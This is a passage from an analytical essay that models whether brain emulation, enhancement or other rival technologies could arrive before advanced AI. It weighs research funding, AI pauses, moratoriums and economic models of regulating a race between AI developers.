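Each doubling multiplies the rival's chance by 1.5, so five doublings multiply it by about 7.6. Funding a single step can't raise the chance that much. Even finishing that step overnight would leave four more, and the rival's chance would be only 1.2%.

Spreading the money across steps is also better value if every step costs the same to speed up. Suppose that doubling the rate of one step costs $100 million and that the increase in rate is proportional to the money added. With $500 million, a donor could double all five rates, giving the rival a 3.1% chance of arriving before AI, or make one step six times as fast, giving it a 0.9% chance. Speeding up a slow step raises the rival's chance more than speeding up a fast one, but doubling the rate of any one step can at most double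 that chance.

More money may not shorten part of each step, because animals have to grow or one experiment has to finish before researchers can design the next. In the last column of the table, each step begins with a year of unavoidable waiting, and funding speeds up only the remaining nine years.

| Effect of extra funding | Chance of arriving before AI | Chance with one unavoidable year in each step |
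|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| One step twice as fast | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| One step six times as fast | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| All steps twice as fast | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| All steps ten times as fast | 40% | 16% |
| No limit on speed | 100% | 37% |

The unavoidable waits add up to five years, and AI has a 63% chance of arriving in that time. So no amount of money can raise the other technology's chance of arriving first above 37%.

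The value of extra funding also depends on how far away AI is. The table assumes a mean wait of five years. In the version without unavoidable waits, doubling all five rates would raise the rival's chance from 13% to 33% if the mean wait for AI were 20 years, and from about 0.01% to 0.2% if it were two years.

### What emulation researchers could spend it on

In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) describes three programs he considers necessary before work on a faithful human emulation can start.

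| Program | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Emulate a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's | About $100 million | 3–8 years |
| Trace neurons in brain scans without human checking | $5–50 million | 3–5 years |
| Test whether a neuron's structure predicts its activity | $50–100 million | 2–10 years |

Together they would cost $155 million to $250 million, less than AI companies spend on research and development in a day. But even if a donor paid for all three now and they ran at the same time, they would finish in about 2029 at the earliest, and perhaps as late as 2036. Work on a faithful human emulation would not begin until then.

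The $100 million budget for a small brain is also incomplete. Most of it would pay for recording and mapping the brains of about 50 animals. Schons expects to need further experiments on how connections change and how chemical signals such as hormones affect the brain, but he doesn't estimate their cost because he considers it too uncertain.

Far larger sums would be hard to use at present. The project's three-page summary lists ideas by price, starting at $100,000. The only idea priced at $10 billion or more is an international program to emulate a human brain, which the summary places "in about a decade or more".

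Better methods may save more time than larger budgets for existing methods. Schons expects a map of a mouse brain to take about five years because of the new tracing software and tissue methods, while the Wellcome Trust estimated up to 17 years in 2023. A grant to a team with a promising new method could therefore be worth far more than its share of the field's spending, although nobody can be sure in advance which grant will be.

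Experiments on living animals are harder to speed up. A team from Harvard, the Janelia Research Campus and Google needed hundreds of attempts to record a young zebrafish's brain activity and then scan the same brain. The successful attempt recorded about 70,000 neurons. According to Schons, the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, though he expects later datasets to be much cheaper. A larger budget might have let the team try several fish at once, but the researchers would still have had to make each failed attempt before they could learn from it.

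### How much time would $100 million save?

The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million before advanced AI arrives would bring emulation forward by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 months (six to nine days). The memo assumes that AI will come first in any case, so the spending would shorten the wait for emulation after AI arrives but would not change the order.

The estimate multiplies the time that all early emulation research would save by the donor's share of the spending.

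| Time until advanced AI | Other spending on emulation by then | Donor's share | Time saved by all early research | Time saved by the donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 months | 0.1 months |

A later arrival gives researchers more time to produce something useful, but it also makes the donor's $100 million a smaller part of the total. These effects roughly cancel, except in the 20-year case.

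The savings are small partly because the memo expects the slowest task after AI arrives to be learning how neurons process signals and change with experience. This would take 3 to 12 months, it estimates, because each batch of laboratory neurons needs one to three months to mature. Researchers would need at least two batches, one to work out the rules and another to check them. Other teams could build microscopes and scan mice during those months, so having done that work years earlier would save no time.

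The memo also predicts that advanced AI will supersede most of the early research. The most valuable research to fund would be on how neurons change, but almost nobody works on this, and it may require AI that is already close to advanced AI. A map of a mouse brain might remain useful, but only if it recorded the right molecules, and researchers can't know which those are until they understand the neurons better.

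This account of the critical path conflicts with another part of the memo, which calls the steps "largely serial". In that version, two to four months of tests on mice follow the neuron experiments, and a human scan takes another two to four months. If the steps are serial, early work on mice or microscopes could save some time. But $100 million would buy at most about 3% of the microscopes needed. By the memo's figures, the parts for each one cost $50,000 to $100,000, and scanning a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 of them.

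A more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes every dollar earns the field's average return, so it can't account for a grant that leads to a breakthrough. The figures for the time saved by all early research are also guesses with no calculation behind them, and the author used Claude extensively for the rough calculations and the writing. The estimate could easily be several times too low. Even if it were ten times too low, $100 million would save about three months, and emulation would still come after AI.

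Larger grants have sharply diminishing returns. The memo estimates that $10 million would save 0.15 months and $1 billion would save 0.5 months, so a hundred times the money saves little more than three times as much time. A field of a few hundred people can't spend $1 billion quickly, because it takes years to train researchers and build laboratories. If AI is less than five years away, the author expects basically no useful effect.

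Saving a few days could still matter if governments were holding AI back until emulations were ready. The memo considers a moratorium, an enforced halt to AI development, that has a constant chance of collapsing each month. It assumes that emulations take 12 months to build. Finishing 0.3 months early helps only if the moratorium would have collapsed during those last nine days. This is most likely when the moratorium's expected length is also 12 months, and even then the chance is only

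0.3 / (12 × 2.718) = 0.009, or 0.9%.

A much weaker moratorium would probably collapse too early for the saving to help, and a much stronger one would last long enough without it. Since the timing is unlikely to be ideal, the memo uses 0.3%. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful, a 10% chance that the world would agree to a moratorium if they were, and a benefit of 10 percentage points off the risk of catastrophe if they arrived in time:

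0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003, or three in a million.

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, this would save about 24,000 lives on average. That isn't negligible for $100 million, but the memo compares it with other ways of reducing the same risk. It concludes that spending $10 million on emulation might be worthwhile but spending $1 billion would not be.

### The case for trying anyway

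Some researchers have argued for a much faster whole brain emulation program. In May 2023, the nonprofit Foresight Institute invited thirty people to a workshop near Oxford on whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation and so reduce the risk from AI. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) states that this would work only if advanced AI is not extremely close, a concerted effort can speed up emulation significantly, and the effort does not create other serious risks.

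The speakers disagreed about how much time they had. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years. This would help only if advanced AI arrived after May 2028. He thought a team could scan every synapse in a brain within a year for less than $100 million, and that the kind of AI behind language models could learn to interpret the scan. The 2026 memo puts the cost of a scan at about $4 billion, even using methods that nobody has yet combined. McIntyre's schedule now looks far too short, since nobody has mapped even a whole mouse brain.

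David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, presented a plan for the case where AI was ten years away, arriving in about 2033. Researchers would scan enlarged brain tissue and learn how synapses work from slices of human brain and small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue. AI would then fill in the missing values. This resembles the approach Zanichelli and colleagues now favor for large brains. But 2033 is about 15 years earlier than the date Schons calls optimistic for a human emulation.

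The workshop itself awarded only $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 to the three project proposals that participants voted best. The winning team planned to spend its grant on another workshop, where participants would write a survey of scanning methods. Foresight Institute has since started a larger grants program. The participants also identified obstacles other than money. Universities often sideline risky engineering projects, and emulation would probably need a fairly large organization with a shared goal.

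Eon is trying to move faster with private money. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, whereas even Schons's optimistic date is the mid-2030s. Eon might well produce a virtual mouse sooner, but if the mouse had the same limits as the virtual fly, Eon would not be much closer to emulating a person.

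Another argument is that emulation could be a hedge against slow progress in AI. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, starts from an essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the arrival of AI as "this decade or bust". Aschenbrenner reasoned that AI companies were increasing their spending too quickly to keep doing so for long. If the boom did not produce advanced AI, progress would probably slow, and advanced AI might take decades more. A rival technology would then have time to catch up, provided people had kept working on it.

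The five-step model gives this argument some support. In the earlier example, where there is a 10% chance that AI's rate is only 0.02, doubling the rates of all five steps raises the rival's chance of coming first from 4.4% to 9.0%. Nearly half of that gain comes from the unlikely future in which AI develops slowly.

Emulation seems most worth funding as a hedge in case AI arrives late, because that case requires only a reasonable chance of a delay. It favors steady support over a crash program, since a donor would have decades to increase spending if AI did slow down. But it is a weak reason to fund emulation in the hope of beating AI this decade, and AI progress in 2026 has made a long delay less likely.

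### Funding smarter people

Investors already put far more money into connecting brains to computers than into emulating brains. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded to connect people with AI, raised $252 million, about ten times what emulation probably receives in a year. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion in financing and commitments for 31 companies that make brain implants or related devices. One of them, Science Corporation, announced a $400 million funding round in November 2026.

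Much of this money is for medicine. Bloomberg's *Neuralink Rival Science Raises $230 Million for Eye Implant* (2026) describes Science's plan to sell an implant for blindness. Sales of such products could pay for better electrodes and safer surgery, which an enhancement company would also need, but better electrodes alone would not make a healthy person reason better.

One group at the Foresight workshop proposed running many small experiments to find a useful method. Each would cost less than $1 million, and the initial set would take under six months. The group would then fund fewer experiments as it learned which methods worked. This is a sensible way to search when nobody knows the answer, and it risks little money. But for a method to matter before advanced AI, the search would have to find it soon, and AI would have to arrive late enough for the method to pass safety trials and reach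 the people who needed it.

Enhanced embryos could come ahead of AI only if AI arrived after the early 2050s. Extra money could improve the genetic methods or pay for more families to use them, but it would not bring that date closer.

### When large budgets save time

The Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the best-known case of a large budget shortening a schedule. The bomb needed either uranium with a high share of the rare isotope uranium-235, or plutonium, which a nuclear reactor can produce. In 1942, scientists were considering three ways to separate uranium (centrifuges, porous barriers and electromagnets) and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium, and they did not know which method would produce enough material soonest.

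The project's leaders pursued several of these methods at once and began building full-size plants before they knew which would work best. They dropped the centrifuge in late 1942 and added another separation method, based on heat, in 1944. By 1945 they were passing uranium from one kind of plant to another to enrich it further, while reactors in Washington State made plutonium. Both materials were ready that summer.

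They also benefited from parallel work on the bomb itself. In 1944, tests showed that plutonium from the reactors would not work in the simple gun-type design the scientists had planned. A small group was already studying implosion, which uses explosives to compress the plutonium, so the laboratory could move most of its effort there instead of starting again.

In a 1961 paper, *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts*, the economist Richard Nelson explained when it makes sense to develop several designs at once. Early estimates of which design will be best are often poor, but they improve once people start building and testing. If early tests are cheap compared with the whole project, it can be worth starting several designs and dropping the worse ones later. The Manhattan Project went further and paid for several complete plants, because its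 leaders cared more about time than money.

Trying several methods at once can shorten the wait. Suppose each method takes between 5 and 15 years, with every length equally likely. On average, one method takes 10 years, the faster of two independent methods takes 8.3, and the fastest of four takes 7. Adding more methods can't reduce the wait below 5 years. In the five-step model, which has no minimum time, a second independent method doubles the rate of a step. A donor could therefore raise the rival's chance to 3.1% by funding a second method for every step, if five suitable methods existed.

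The Manhattan Project's leaders had such alternatives because they understood most of the physics. They knew what material they needed and roughly how much, and they could measure what each plant produced. Mapping a mouse brain is a fairly similar problem. Researchers can measure progress in neurons traced and dollars per neuron. Either better tracing software or color-coded neurons could remove the main bottleneck, human checking, and a larger budget for both would probably produce a map sooner.

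Turning the map into a working brain is much less like building a bomb. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, so the goal is less well defined. For large brains, Schons knows of no approach more promising than inferring activity from structure, and he warns that it might fail entirely. If researchers have only that one method, a donor can't fund several good ones in parallel.

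Europe has already spent heavily on brain simulation before these questions had answers. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later pursued related goals with roughly €1 billion over a decade. Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but Schons writes that several of its original goals were harder to reach than expected. One of its larger models had 4.2 million neurons, less than a tenth as many as a rat's brain.

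Even a budget the size of the Manhattan Project's would be small compared with AI's. The project cost about $2 billion at the time, or over $30 billion in today's dollars. AI companies spend several times that on research and development every year.

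## Can regulation change which technology comes first?

A government that cannot match the AI companies' spending could try to slow them down instead of funding a rival technology. A rule on AI can affect the order of arrival in four ways: by delaying AI directly through a temporary ban on some of the work, by raising costs so that the same budget buys less progress, by sending people and money to other fields, and by moving AI research to a country where the rule does not apply.

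Regulation can help a rival technology overtake AI by delaying AI, raising its costs, or shifting people and money to the rival. Developers who relocate to avoid the regulation don't help the rival, because the order of arrival doesn't depend on where someone builds the first advanced AI. Relocating only reduces the delay the regulation would otherwise have caused.

The effect of higher costs depends on how strongly AI's progress responds to the amount of research. The rival in the earlier example has five steps left, each with a rate of 0.1 a year, and a 0.4% chance of arriving before AI, which has a rate of 0.2. If tests and audits make AI research 25% more expensive and budgets stay the same, companies can afford 20% less of it. If AI's rate falls in proportion, to 0.16, the rival's chance doubles to 0.8%. If the rate instead follows the square root of the amount of research, the rival's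 chance rises only to 0.6%.

Diverting research from AI to another technology is harder. Higher fuel prices moved car makers' research towards electric vehicles, but those firms could sell electric cars to their existing customers. AI researchers who find one kind of work restricted will probably switch to another kind of AI. Brain emulation is too small a field to hire many of them, unless the government that restricted AI also funded emulation research.

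### Pauses in the five-step model

During a complete pause, AI completes no steps, while the rival continues at 0.1 steps a year. In five years, the rival completes half a step on average. The table shows the chance of each outcome, using the Poisson formula for events that happen at a constant rate, and then the chance that the rival finishes its remaining steps before AI after the pause.

| Steps the rival completes in five years | Chance of this | Chance of then beating AI | Product |
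|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 0.4% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 30.3% | 1.2% | 0.37% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 3.7% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 11.1% | 0.14% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 33.3% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 100% | 0.02% |
| **Total** | | | **1.1%** |

A five-year pause therefore raises the rival's chance of coming first from 0.4% to 1.1%, and a 20-year pause raises it to 12%. In 20 years, the rival completes two steps on average and has only a 5% chance of completing all five before AI research resumes.

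The next table compares this rival with two others. One has the same five steps but completes each in half the time, perhaps because money and people have moved to it from AI. The other needs a single breakthrough, which occurs at a rate of 0.02 a year.

| Length of the pause | Five steps | Five steps, each twice as fast | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 3.1% | 9% |
| 1 year | 0.5% | 3.8% | 11% |
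| 5 years | 1.1% | 8.4% | 18% |
| 10 years | 2.8% | 20% | 26% |
| 20 years | 12% | 54% | 39% |

A pause and extra funding do much more together than separately. Doubling the speed of every step adds less than 3 percentage points to the rival technology's chance of coming first without a pause, but about 42 points with a 20-year pause.

A permanent slowdown helps the rival more than a pause that causes the same average delay. Permanently halving AI's rate raises its mean wait from 5 years to 10, as a five-year pause does, but it raises the rival's chance of coming first to 3.1% instead of 1.1%. AI has a 5% chance of taking more than 30 years under the slowdown, compared with 0.7% under the pause, and a technology with five steps to go usually needs such a long wait to come first.

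If half of all AI research continued abroad during a five-year pause, AI's rate would fall to 0.1 instead of zero, and the rival's chance of coming first would be 0.7%. If all of it moved abroad without losing any time, that chance would stay at 0.4%.

### How much delay do current proposals offer?

The proposals governments and companies discussed in late 2026 would delay AI by months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) outlined American legislation that includes a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei opposes a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

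Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

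*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to one model after another, but it is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

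Even a complete halt of five months would raise the five-step rival's chance only from 0.41% to 0.45%. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair for a race between companies, but a delay can make a company lose its lead and still make almost no difference to whether AI arrives before emulation.

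Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years, and that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible while it seeks an agreement with China. He would support resuming development, as slowly as possible, only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

A pause by the United States alone would probably not last long enough to help emulation. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest competitor, and thinks the competitor would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses that year as the longest delay a government could accept. If AI development stopped everywhere for a year and then resumed at its old pace, the five-step rival's chance of coming first would rise to 0.5%.

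An American rule might also slow research abroad. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones, and may steal American methods. They would progress more slowly if the American models they learn from were less capable. This makes a domestic rule more effective than it first appears, but the rule would still not produce the decades of delay that the five-step rival needs.

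### Does a pause store up faster progress?

A common objection to pausing AI research is that factories would keep making chips in the meantime, so developers would resume with far more computing power and could make up much of the lost time. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI and resume "in a worse position later on", and prefers to adjust the speed of development as conditions change.

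*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a way to estimate the size of the effect. In its model, computing power doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so speed at any given level of capability doubles every year. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to get from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts. If a company halves the share of its computing power that goes to research, the same progress takes 22.1 months, only about four months longer.

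The same assumptions show what happens after a complete pause. Suppose research stops for the first 12 months but computing power keeps growing. If *T* is the total time in months,

2^(*T*/12) = 2^(12/12) + 2^(18/12) − 1 = 3.83,

which makes *T* about 23.2 months. The remaining work takes 11.2 months instead of 18, so a 12-month pause delays AI by only 5.2 months. A five-year pause would delay it by 43 months, because the work that followed would take only about one month. However long the pause, the extra chips can save at most the 18 months that the work would have taken anyway.

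Cheaper chips developed during a pause cannot make AI arrive earlier than it would have without the pause, as long as the chips would have been developed anyway. In the five-step model, if cheaper computing doubles AI's rate after five years with or without a pause, the rival technology's chance of arriving first is 0.09% without a pause and 0.23% with a five-year one. Both chances are lower than when AI's rate stays constant, but the pause still multiplies the rival's chance by the same factor, about 2.7.

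Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate under any rule, which may exaggerate the problem. Companies buy chips largely because they expect to train and sell better models, so a long pause would probably reduce their orders. A government could also limit how much computing power companies use for AI research after the pause. The AI Futures Project favors such limits, which would still let companies use the new chips to serve customers.

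While a training run is postponed, researchers keep finding better methods, and these accumulate just as chips do. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, warns that this creates an "algorithmic overhang", because the next model benefits from all the improvements at once. This may be why Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. annawang proposes a waiting period on the use of new models instead, which lets training continue and avoids part of the problem.

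### A moratorium that may collapse

A pause may also end earlier than intended. The moratorium in the 2026 memo begins after advanced AI exists and has a constant chance of collapsing each month. Developers may not build more capable AI, but they may use the AI they already have, which lets an emulation project finish in 12 months. Since advanced AI has already arrived before emulation, the remaining question is whether emulation can arrive before superintelligence.

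The 0.9% given earlier for the benefit of finishing 0.3 months sooner is the highest value of a general formula. If *h* is the chance of collapse each month, the moratorium lasts *t* months with a probability of *e*^(−*ht*), and the benefit is about

0.3 × *h* × *e*^(−12*h*).

The table shows the result for moratoriums of different average lengths (1/*h*).

| Average length of the moratorium | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Gain from finishing 0.3 months sooner |
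|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2 points |
| 6 months | 14% | 0.7 points |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9 points |
| 24 months | 61% | 0.8 points |
| 60 months | 82% | 0.4 points |

Someone who wanted emulation to come before superintelligence would do better to work on making a moratorium last than on speeding up emulation. In the middle column, doubling the moratorium's average length from 12 to 24 months adds 24 percentage points to the chance that emulation arrives in time, while $100 million of early research adds 0.9 points.

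A moratorium this short can matter only because existing AI speeds up work on the rival technology. In the five-step model, a one-year pause before advanced AI gave the rival a 0.5% chance, because it still had decades of work left. Here, with that help, the remaining work takes one year. A rule that banned using existing AI as well as developing stronger AI would remove the help.

Assuming a constant chance of collapse is also a simplification. An agreement might become more stable as inspectors gained experience. But if chips continued to improve, each year a smaller group could afford enough of them to break the agreement, and *h* would rise.

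### Models of slowing a risky technology

Economists have begun to study how fast a society should let a dangerous technology develop. Most of this work concerns one technology and the firms that build it.

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) examines how quickly different parts of the economy should adopt a new technology while people are still learning about its dangers. Adoption should usually start slowly and then accelerate. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because there is more to lose if it turns out to be dangerous. Firms adopt too quickly when others bear part of the damage. Applying the same rule to every sector reduces this problem but generally doesn't fully correct it.

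The second technology in this model is the old one that the economy already uses. The *Online Appendix* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows that if the old technology improves faster, less damage is needed to justify holding back the new one, so a good alternative is a reason for more caution. But because that alternative already exists, the model cannot show whether regulation would help an unfinished technology overtake another.

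*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop the same technology. Each firm advances at a constant speed until it decides to stop, and it can't start again. Its profits rise with its own progress and fall with its competitor's. Further development by the leading firm risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, but using what they have already built is safe.

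A firm whose competitor has stopped compares the percentage increase in profits from further development with the added risk of disaster. If another month of development would raise its profits by 3% and carry a 1% risk of disaster, it continues, but if the risk is 4%, it stops. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by the point where the risk would exceed the gain for two equally advanced firms. They go at least as far as a single firm with no competitor would.

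In the model, if each firm would be slow to learn that the other had stopped, both may continue until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to respond in time. They are certain to continue if each thinks the other is too likely to be a type that never stops. Faster detection does not always help, since a firm may prefer to wait for proof that its competitor has stopped. The model does not include a rival technology, but it suggests that a pause depends on how quickly countries or companies can verify each other's behavior. A rival technology could benefit from a pause only while it lasted.

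Gan's paper on prizes considers three AI companies that each choose how much of their computing power to devote to research. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning the market, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake. Each company therefore ignores most of the danger that its own speed creates. In Gan's main example, the companies get through the dangerous final stage in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all had to follow the common rule that was best for them as a group, that stage would take 69 months and the risk would be 4%.

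The extra 51 months is much longer than the delay Amodei's waiting period would bring. A complete halt of that length would raise the five-step rival's chance to about 1%. By Gan's formula, a delay that long would require the companies to cut research from 50% of their computing power to about 0.06%, because the growth in computing power makes up for any milder cut.

Restraint by one company achieves much less, because its competitors only partly slow down. Gan also examines the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so it does not slow the race in the model. The model's three companies are all building the same technology, and none can switch to a safer one.

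The results depend heavily on the inputs, several of which are judgments by the AI Futures Project. For example, if the final stage takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no level of competition in the model can explain why the companies devote half their computing power to research. The 69-month estimate is stronger evidence that a binding common rule could cause a long delay than it is of the delay's length.

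Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* asks whether a government can promise both a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on delay. The model has one company, and nobody knows in advance how productive its safety research will be. At full speed, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows if nobody had done any safety research. Reducing the danger that much means halving it 5.84 times. With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes about 2.94 months, so the minimum is

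5.84 × 2.94 = 17.2 months.

The government can allow 30 months in total, 18 for development and 12 for delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2 / 30), the government could not keep both promises under any rule. It could keep both with one policy if the research were 69% as productive as assumed. Under this policy, the company spends the first year only on safety research. It then repeats its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, because its total has quadrupled. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose about 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

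The only competitor in this paper is another developer, represented by the 12-month deadline. The paper leaves out rival technologies, but its deadline shows why AI regulation is unlikely to help them much. A government that fears losing to another country will want the shortest delay that makes AI safe enough, whereas emulation would need a delay of decades.

An older model suggests that slowing AI does not always improve the outcome for its developers either. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams that can follow safety procedures or skip them to go faster. If skipping them makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, regulation helps only when skipping carries a 33–78% risk of disaster. At higher risks, teams choose safety without a rule, and at lower risks they are better off on average skipping the procedures. In the main version, a disaster harms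 only the team that causes it, but Han and colleagues report similar results when the others share the harm. This model, too, has no rival technology.

A competing technology that is still in development could strengthen or weaken the case for delaying AI. If a society expected a safer technology to do the same work within a few years, it would have more reason to delay AI, but AI companies that feared losing their market to that technology would also have more reason to hurry.

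### Rules that slow the rivals

Governments already restrict heritable genome editing, another potentially transformative technology, more tightly than AI. Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell, so that the resulting person can pass the change to their descendants. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty, prohibits this kind of editing in the countries that have ratified the treaty. In the United States, Congress has used the Food and Drug Administration's budget since late 2015 to stop the agency from considering trials. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national rules in 2020 and found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing and none that expressly allowed it.

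Scientists had also tried to restrain themselves. In December 2015, the organizers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy before the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed to the practice. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

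The restraint therefore failed to prevent the first demonstration, which counts as arrival, but it seems to have prevented wider use. In the years after He's announcement, no other team publicly confirmed a birth. The rules were probably only part of the reason. Editing can damage an embryo's chromosomes, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can avoid it by testing their embryos instead. Few companies were losing money because of the ban, whereas a ban on advanced AI would have to withstand far more commercial pressure.

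Research on gene editing continued in the meantime. Britain licensed gene-editing experiments on embryos in 2016, and in 2023 British and American regulators approved the first treatment that uses CRISPR, for blood disorders in living patients. The tools improved while the ban on their most controversial use stayed in place, much as chips might improve during a pause in AI. Here too, developers may move abroad to avoid a ban. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, an American start-up with $30 million for research on embryo editing, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

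Relaxing the rules on embryos would probably not change the order by itself. Intelligence depends on very many genes, most with tiny effects, and nobody has shown how to edit enough of them safely. Parents in the United States can already choose among their embryos using genetic scores, but in 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated the likely gain at about 2.5 IQ points. Even a much better method would not affect the order until the children grew up.

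Looser rules on enhancement could decide which technology comes first if AI were paused for a very long time, but would make almost no difference otherwise. Suppose, as an invented example, that enhancement would take exactly 25 years to produce adult researchers, or 20 under looser rules. If AI's arrival rate is 0.2 a year, looser rules would raise enhancement's chance of coming first from 0.7% to 1.8%. If governments also paused AI for 20 years, looser rules would raise that chance from 37% to 100%.

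Rules on brain implants cause shorter delays. In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to test a high-risk implant in people, and then its approval to sell it. According to Reuters, the agency rejected an application from Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, in early 2022 because of safety concerns. The FDA allowed a trial in May 2023, and the first patient received an implant in January 2024. The rejection may have delayed Neuralink by a little over a year.

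The agency weighs an implant's risks against its medical benefits. Letting a paralyzed person control a computer again can justify the risks of brain surgery. So far, a healthy person who wants to think better would take the same risks without a comparable benefit. A more permissive regulator could let companies try more ideas, but looser rules alone would not produce the discovery that enhancement still needs.

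If approval were one of the five remaining steps, abolishing it would raise the technology's chance of arriving before AI from 0.4% to 1.2%. Even that is probably an overestimate, because a first demonstration requires permission for a trial but not approval for sale. Looser rules could also slow a field if they led to a serious accident. In 1999 an 18-year-old, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA suspended the university's trials, and investors and researchers stayed wary of gene therapy for years.
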